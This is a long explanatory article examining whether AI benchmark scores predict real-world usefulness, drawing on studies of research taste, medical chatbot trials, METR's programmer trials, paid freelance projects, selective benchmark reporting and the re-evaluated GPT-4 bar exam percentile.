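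*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this judgement, the choice of experiments once the problem is set. It uses eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and a second model, the same one for every participant, writes and runs the code. The tested model then reads the results and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 GPU hours or 120 hours have passed. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions.

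The result is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert attempt needs 20 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, and results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. An attempt by the model cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

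Participants could see a reliable score after each experiment, which real research rarely provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant and the experts it was compared with could see their scores. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

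The benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) covers the choice of what to work on, which TasteVal leaves out. The model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

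The two findings are compatible. In TasteVal, a model can try something, see the result and correct course, and the final score shows who did better. *TASTE* requires it to judge a project before anyone has worked on it. The answer key in *TASTE* also consists of experts' preferences, and the 77% figure implies that experts often disagree. A model that disagrees with them may have poor judgement, or it may occasionally be right. Someone would have to carry out both projects to find out.

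*The Tasteful Agent* does this for smaller decisions. It takes points in an AI agent's past work where there were two ways to proceed, runs both to the end, and counts the one with the better outcome as the right answer, so the answer doesn't depend on experts' opinions. This is practical for a choice whose consequences appear within hours, but a research programme may take years to succeed or fail.

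### Understanding

A model can give the right answer with full, partial or no understanding of the problem. One way to tell these cases apart is to test whether it can use the same idea in different ways. *PotARCin* (2026) does this with ARC puzzles. Besides producing the correct grid, a model must define the rule, classify examples, generate new ones, edit them and apply the rule in reverse.

Three leading models from spring 2026, all at low reasoning settings, produced the correct grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles in version 1's training set but passed all five additional tests on only 38% to 58%. If failures on the five tests had been unrelated, the models would have passed all five on 30% to 40% of the puzzles. If the models had inferred each rule either completely or not at all, the figure would have been close to their result on the hardest single test, 67% to 76%. The actual results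 fall in between, which suggests that the models inferred many rules only partly.

Later models may do better. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning moves. A player that can do this understands the game in a practical sense, whether or not the model has an inner life.

Mathematicians have also questioned whether people still gain understanding when a machine finds the answer. In 2026 OpenAI solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories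 accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that the real goal of mathematics is understanding, that a solution is only a proxy for it, and that companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. For centuries, nobody could solve a famous problem without understanding something new, so a solution was good evidence that mathematics had advanced. If companies can now collect solutions faster than mathematicians can absorb them, the number of solved problems becomes a poorer measure of what people understand. The declaration doesn't show that this loss is permanent, since people can study a machine's proof afterwards. Researchers could ask mathematicians who have read such a proof to explain it or to use its method on another problem, which would test how much they had learned in a way that a leaderboard of solved problems can't.

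### Creativity

The writer of a fixed question normally knows the answer, so an original response earns a point only if it happens to match that answer. Researchers who want to measure creativity therefore have to judge ideas they didn't foresee.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and classify 540 solutions that models had submitted in TasteVal. "Tuned" solutions adjusted a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contained a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

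The experts' results cast doubt on this apparent limit. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. Combining known methods is a sensible strategy for anyone with 40 hours of computing time and a score to raise. The tasks gave people and models little reason to invent, so they can't show which is more inventive.

*rTaste* (2026) gave models more freedom by asking them to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction. They usually tested the paper's own claims or extended it in ways that many researchers would think of. However, *rTaste* had no human baseline, and most researchers' proposals might also be fairly predictable.

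*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research ideas with papers that people published after the models' training data ended. Matching a published paper can't be the measure of creativity, because the most original idea might be one that the whole field overlooked. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI therefore judged the ones without a match. They rated the models' ideas as less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. But published papers describe completed work, while the models' proposals are untested, so a comparison with people's untested proposals would be fairer.

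The ARC Prize organisers also regard invention as the main remaining gap. They describe the recent mathematical proofs as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can create new ideas. Its designers will need a way to recognise good ideas they haven't thought of themselves. Mathematicians can check an unexpected proof line by line, but in most other fields people recognise a good new idea only after arguing about it or trying it out.

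### Social skill

Riemer and Peter's example of a lawyer with a nervous client shows why social skill is hard to test with fixed questions. The lawyer's first reply changes what the client says next, so nobody can write out the correct conversation in advance. The same sentence may also reassure one client and offend another.

Votes on Chatbot Arena record how real people react to a model, but mostly how much they like an answer when they first read it. The experimental version of Llama 4 did well there with long answers full of emoticons. A good adviser sometimes has to say something unwelcome, which may lose a vote but still help the person. Tests of work skills often involve no other people. Jaffe and Sherburn note that none of their tasks requires real-time coordination with others, which they count as one way the tasks are simpler than real research.

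A better test would follow people through whole conversations and check later whether they made a better decision or settled a dispute. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and its results would depend on who took part. Without such evidence, it would be premature to say whether models have social skill.

### Can a list of human abilities cover everything?

Some researchers have tried to fill the gaps by listing all the main human mental abilities and testing each one. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed from decades of human test results. The abilities include general knowledge, visual processing and long-term memory storage.

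A profile of this kind can reveal a weakness that an average over exams would hide. The total is less useful because a system that had nine perfect abilities but could not form lasting memories would score 90%, although an employee who forgot everything overnight could not do most jobs.

A list of human abilities may not suit machines. Psychologists separated these abilities by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people, and machines' abilities may divide up differently. For example, Desai and colleagues found that tests labelled "reasoning" and tests labelled "knowledge" measure almost the same thing in current language models. Mitchell reports a more basic objection from scholars who think a language model is less like an individual mind than like a technology that gives people access to what others have learned, such as a library or the printing press. If they are right,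 it makes little sense to give a model an intelligence test.

This objection has less force when the question is practical. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can take over someone's work needs to check the abilities the work requires, whether or not the machine has a mind. But a list of human abilities is a poor guide to what machines can do that people can't. Psychologists had no reason to test for abilities no person has, such as reading a whole library overnight.

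## Do high scores carry over to real work and to ordinary users?

To test a benchmark's predictive validity, one can check whether models with high scores help people get things done. This doesn't require a theory of mental abilities. The results so far are mixed. Chatbots that pass medical exams did little to help members of the public, and experienced programmers took longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. But AI systems have since become far better at paid freelance projects, and they have settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

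### Chatbots that pass medical exams

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to respond as if the problems were their own. Three doctors wrote these ten scenarios. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

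The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, respectively. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group did.

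The scoring may explain part of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, so a model that lists five has more chances to be right than participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The gap between models and users was much smaller for the course of action, where everyone gave a single answer.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the models' knowledge got lost.

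| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16, the participant never added more symptoms. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

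The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their final answers. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those participants wrote down, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Doctors learn to ask for the details that patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's problem and a case that someone has already put into words. It cites a classic study of 80 new patients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one. An exam question doesn't require this questioning, because its writer has already chosen the relevant facts.

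Exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the chatbots. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while people using it scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Some of this may be noise, since only six questions dealt with tinnitus and ten with bleeding around the brain. The trial shows that a model can pass the exam without helping its users, but with only three models it can't show whether the one with the best exam score is usually the best one to consult.

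Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real ones. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Its results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

### Would newer chatbots do better?

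The Oxford participants took part between August and October 2024, so the models they used are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

Most later tests have not included users. Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints* describes a study that tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 real patients' cases. The models had to classify each case as an emergency, a matter for a doctor or something the patient could deal with at home. Accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4, and the best version reached 74%. In HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, the researcher Marvin Kopka says that better exam results don't necessarily benefit patients in practice.

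Models can be too cautious, but they can also understate how urgent a case is. Digital Health Insights reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, was tested on 60 cases written by clinicians and recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors.

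These studies suggest that the models fall short too, not just ordinary users. On their own, the models in the Oxford study nearly always named a relevant condition but were mediocre at judging urgency. A better exam score could reflect more knowledge of diseases and still be a poor measure of that judgement.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, tested somewhat newer models with the public. According to its registry entry, 6,360 participants assessed a written case, then used either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models and assessed it again. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, argues in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that AI systems need tests with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need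 clinical trials.

### Code that passes the tests

High benchmark scores should be more likely to carry over to real work in programming, because programmers use AI a great deal and SWE-bench takes its tasks from real projects. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reported on two trials that measured whether AI saved programmers time.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects, each meant to take an hour or two. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the participants and outside experts had expected it to save time.

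The slowdown was surprising because the best models of early 2025 could already complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR suspected that automatic tests don't measure much of what makes code usable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, and its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. But METR examined 15 of the attempts by hand, and none was ready to use.

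Four of those 15 passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such an attempt, about a third of the time the original programmers needed for a whole task. The model saved some work, but a programmer would still have had to read its code and find the faults.

A larger comparison followed in March 2026. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written repairs for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 human repairs that their projects had previously accepted. The maintainers didn't know which repairs came from AI, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half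 of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests failed the review. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' review than on the automatic tests.

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found tests that reject correct repairs. METR found that the tests also pass repairs a maintainer would reject, often for poor style, but in some cases because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. A score of 60% is therefore no reason to expect a model to fix 60% of a project's bugs unaided. The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can revise a repair after a review.

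Some of the progress on the benchmark was still real. The maintainers' approval rate also rose from older models to newer ones, but about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores. That difference is uncertain, because it shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

METR began its second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to save the returning programmers about 18% of their time and the new ones about 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks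 for the same reason, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Its analysis includes assumptions that deliberately favour AI, to test how much the missing tasks could affect the estimate.

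The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' work now. Programmers are reluctant to work without AI, which is some evidence that the tools have improved, although people can misjudge how much time they save, as participants in the first trial did.

### Paid projects and new proofs

In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter complains that researchers prefer tests that are easy to run, even when those tests cover things few people use language models for. Reiter wants to use AI to support patients and repeatedly found that models wrote things that upset people. No standard test covered this problem, so improvements attracted little attention.

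*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this complaint by giving AI agents real freelance projects that someone had paid for and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

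An agent's success rate greatly affects how much a client can spend on trying it. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, and a client tries an AI agent first, hiring the freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. On average, the client saves money if the attempt, including the client's time to check it, costs less than $500 times the agent's success rate. That limit is $12.50 at a success rate of 2.5%, which would barely pay for the checking, and about $206 at 41.3%.

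The rise is strong evidence against the claim that benchmark gains don't reflect real improvement. If models had improved only through leaked questions and exam practice, they should still be failing nearly all of these projects. Claude Fable 5.2 also beats Claude Opus 5.5 by about 12 points on HLE-Diamond, but no one could tell from that lead that it would succeed on about twice as many freelance projects.

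The Remote Labor Index is also a benchmark, and developers can train their models on similar work. But a model that gets better at freelance projects in general has learned something clients want, which is less obviously true of one that gets better at answering multiple-choice questions. A more serious limit is that someone has already defined each job, so we can learn little from the index about a user who, like many of the Oxford participants, doesn't know which details matter.

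Mathematics also provides evidence that high scores carry over to real work. Scores on FrontierMath have risen steeply, and during 2026 AI also produced new results that mathematicians wanted. Besides the Riemann hypothesis and the problem about fluid flow, these results concerned a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Leaked answers can't explain these results, because nobody had the answers beforehand.

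The proofs don't show how often AI fails at such problems, since successes get most of the publicity. The proofs may also take far more computation than an ordinary user can buy. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the fluid-flow problem. Mathematics also resembles a benchmark because a computer can check the answer, which it can't do with advice to a worried patient.

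### Do economic benchmarks add anything to exams?

Leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, and companies use them to decide which model to buy. *One Capability or Many?* examines whether four of these benchmarks measure anything that general test scores don't. GDPval consists of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench consists of jobs that an agent does by typing commands. τ²-Bench tests agents that use software tools, and τ³-Banking does the same for banking procedures. The analysis uses 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) that had scores on these four benchmarks and on eight others.

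The paper's structural test checks whether the four benchmarks measure a separate economic factor. If they do, a model that is unusually good at one of them for its general level should tend to be good at the others. A factor counts as real only if it explains more of the variation in scores than one would expect in random data of the same size. The first factor explained 9.53 of the 12 units of variation (one per benchmark), or 79%. The second explained only 0.91 and needed more than 1.57 to stand out from chance. The test therefore found a single general factor, even after an adjustment for newer models' higher scores.

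The predictive test hides one economic benchmark and estimates the models' scores on it from the other eleven. One estimate uses the average of the eleven scores, and the other uses three factors extracted from them. The paper compares their mean squared errors (MSE), on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1:

$$\Delta\text{MSE} = \text{MSE}_{\text{average}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{three factors}} = 0.037$$

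The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), but it is small. The average alone explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%.

The two tests give different results because one can detect smaller effects than the other. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite large to stand out from noise. A small gain in prediction is easier to detect because both methods make predictions for the same models, so one can compare their errors model by model.

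The gain also doesn't show that there is a special ability for paid work. Three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. The advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, although these were less accurate overall. The main result for a buyer is that a general average contains most of the information in the economic benchmarks. But the average largely follows release date, so it helps less in choosing between two models released in the same month.

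Both tests show how well some of the leaderboard's benchmarks predict others, and neither includes any work outside the leaderboard. If all twelve benchmarks overstated models' usefulness in the same way, the tests would not detect it.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested models on routine office tasks, such as finding total sales in a database. Standard rankings predicted the results poorly, and newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones. This gives companies a reason to test models on their own tasks. However, Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which created the benchmark, and nearly all of the 35 configurations used open models from 2024 and 2025, so the finding may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

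### Why productivity figures can't settle the question

If models are as useful as their scores suggest, we might expect workers to produce more. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, growth at the low end of its range over the past two years. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

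Such figures would look unimpressive even if the models were very useful to their users, because many people don't use them. Only 16% of US employees use AI at work every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). If AI saved these employees a fifth of their time on a quarter of their work, they would save 5% of their working time, but that is only 0.8% of the working time of all employees. If the gain built up over several years, it would be very hard to distinguish from the usual changes in productivity.

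Some of METR's programmers said they attempted different kinds of work when they had AI, so the hours they saved on a given task don't measure the value they gained. Counting output can overstate the gain, because AI can make a program longer, or a team can split one job into several, without getting more done. Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't can also mislead, because early adopters may already have been better run.

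Companies also need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, and they pay for software and training before they see the benefit. Productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 can't reflect Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic released its results in November.

Results from trials with people are also delayed. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published their results 16 months later, in February 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index took only 13 months to rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

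## How do benchmark results feed public hype?

A company can publish benchmark scores on the day it releases a model, while trials with real users can take more than a year to publish. In the first weeks after a release, journalists, investors and officials may have little else to judge the model by. Critics say this feeds a hype cycle, in which expectations rise beyond what the evidence supports and disappointment follows.

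*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how scores reach different groups and what each group can't see. Consumers find scores on leaderboards or in the news. Funders look at scores, adoption and press coverage. Regulators can read public results and audits, but they can't directly observe what a model can do or whether its users are satisfied. Dave and colleagues built a simulation from this description to generate hypotheses. Showing that real people behave this way would require evidence from actual releases.

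### What companies choose to announce

Information is first lost in the announcement, because the company chooses which scores to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the main announcements for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they named 231 benchmarks.

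Few of those benchmarks help a reader compare companies. Most of them, 146 (63.2%), were used by only one developer, including 89 (38.5%) that appeared in just one release. The other 85 were each used by two or more developers, but only 17 were used by six or more. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, so two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time.

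Some of this variety is harmless, because the study covers models that produce images, audio or video as well as text, and a mathematics competition can't measure the quality of a video. The figures pool them all, so they probably overstate how hard it is to compare two chatbots.

The inconsistent labels are harder to excuse. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the releases presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Readers could therefore take results on the same test as evidence of different abilities.

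Companies also like tests with broad names. In 74.5% of the announcements, they included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. These tests are narrower than they sound. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology. Two others, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, are presented as ways to track progress towards "Expert AGI", meaning a system that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

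Baack and colleagues argue that a company that highlights such scores implies its model is getting closer to replacing human workers. That is plausible, but they didn't ask any readers how they interpreted the announcements. They make a stronger claim about GPQA Diamond, whose makers wanted to study how people could check answers that even experts find hard to verify. Baack and colleagues think a high score on it suggests that a model has become too capable for humans to oversee. A company might also quote the score simply because the benchmark is hard and well known.

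None of the 231 benchmarks tested for social bias or for resistance to hidden instructions that hijack a model. Companies usually put such results in longer technical documents, which the study left out, so this finding covers only what companies advertise. Developers had made 36 of the benchmarks wholly or partly themselves and used them to test their own models. About half of those 36 dated from 2025.

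Warnings about what a score means can also get lost. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam wrote that a high score would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence or the ability to do research independently. A bar chart with only the exam's name and a percentage leaves that out. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that this kind of overselling makes the public think AI is becoming more human-like, and makes journalists and policymakers feel that they can't help shape it. Confirming these effects would take surveys.

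Baack and colleagues also say that criticism of a test has little effect on its popularity. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that many of its chemistry and biology answers were wrong. But the exam only came out that January, so even a steady rate of mentions would have put nearly half of them after the report. Companies kept using the exam, but the figure can't show how many would have used it without the criticism.

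They conclude that benchmarks in announcements are "flexible narrative devices" that companies use to tell a story of progress. The counts are good evidence that companies choose their tests selectively, but they don't show why, and a single year of announcements can't show whether the practice has grown.

### Extending the line

Campolo (2025) argues in *State-of-the-Art* that steady gains on benchmarks also lead people to expect similar gains in future. When models approach the maximum score on a test, researchers design a harder test, and the series of records continues. Campolo thinks this expectation is oddly conservative, because people picture the future as more of the present. This is a hypothesis about research culture, and Campolo doesn't test it against anyone's forecasts.

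A benchmark score can't keep rising at a steady rate indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%. On MMLU, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to just over 90% in 2024, or about 11.5 points a year. At that rate it would have passed 100% in 2025. People who expect the progress to continue must therefore be extrapolating something else, such as the ability they think the score measures. If the test measures that ability badly, their forecast will contain the same error.

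Extending a trend can also lead people to underestimate future progress. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two new models then substantially exceeded even that faster trend.

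### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* was one of many reports on the result. OpenAI also published much weaker results, such as a score between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam, but the bar exam got far more attention.

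GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report gave no source for its percentile figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found a likely source in a footnote by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam. They wrote that its score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam.

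The 90th percentile figure matches an Illinois chart for February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they tend to get lower scores. On an Illinois chart for July, the same score is at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates also include people retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates. Their average score was about 287.6. To estimate how widely scores varied, he assumed that they followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and used New York's pass mark and pass rate:

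$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Here $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ is the average, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations between them, calculated from the share of candidates who fail. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 35 points, so GPT-4's score is about 0.3 standard deviations above average, or at the 62nd percentile.

Its rank among people who passed is lower still. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, so 69% pass. Another 31% score between 270 and GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore beat 31 of every 69 people who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, but its tables and this calculation give 45%.)

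| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Which row to use depends on the claim. First-time candidates are the natural comparison for a claim about law graduates, and people who passed are a better one for a claim about practising lawyers. February candidates suit neither claim. But the progress from GPT-3.5, which had ranked at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, was real on any of these comparisons.

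The score itself was partly uncertain. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% correct, against the original 75.7%, but the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and other help, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on this half. The written answers had no official marking scheme. The graders were lawyers without training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers whose marks nobody knew.

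Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, two of the original researchers, rejected the criticism. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the 90th percentile conservative because they had thrown out some high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point justifies a comparison with February candidates, and the July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic.

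Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, made an objection that would stand even if the percentile were right. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they point out that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Bar exams give too much weight to knowledge of the subject, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills. They also argue that any two exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work, so practice on old exams can raise a model's score without making it equally useful. (They thought the questions themselves were probably new to GPT-4.)

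They recommended studying professionals who use AI in their work, which is still good advice. They also called the idea of AI replacing professionals "far-fetched", which is harder to defend now that the best agent matches or beats human professionals on about 41% of the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index. But they were right that a bar exam score was poor evidence for such a forecast.

The headline left out the comparison group, the prompt and the uncertain essay marks. Reuters covered the dispute within 11 weeks. Martínez's paper did not appear in a journal until the end of March 2024, a year after OpenAI's announcement. Live Science published *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* about two months later. Nobody has measured how many people who saw the first headline also saw the correction.

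One case doesn't show how the press usually behaves, and broader studies disagree. Baack and colleagues quote the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who says that news coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims about AI at face value. They also cite a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found that the articles didn't necessarily fuel hype, although they treated AI's impact as inevitable.

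### What are investors reacting to?

Share prices seem to offer a cleaner test, because they record what investors do and when. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Both are Chinese models that scored close to the best American ones when they came out.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
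|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount both times. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost the most in 2025, while two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals lost the most in 2026. The table has no 2025 prices for those rivals, so it can't show whether DeepSeek would have hurt them as badly. Nvidia appears in both columns, and its much larger fall in 2025 needs an explanation.

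Taboga attributes the difference to cost. DeepSeek charged $0.55 to process a million input tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $15 for its closest competing model. DeepSeek also reported that training its base model had cost $5.576 million. Outside estimates for other leading models were far higher, such as $79 million for GPT-4. If companies could build leading models so cheaply, they might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 came with no claim of low training costs, and its prices were closer to those of other leading models.

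DeepSeek's cost figure apparently hurt Nvidia more than any benchmark score did. The figure came mostly from the company itself and left out earlier research and trial runs, and later analyses questioned it. The benchmark scores probably mattered too, because a cheap model that performed badly would not have threatened Nvidia.

The timing also suggests that scores alone didn't prompt investors to sell. The scores were available when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but most of the fall came a week later, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated.

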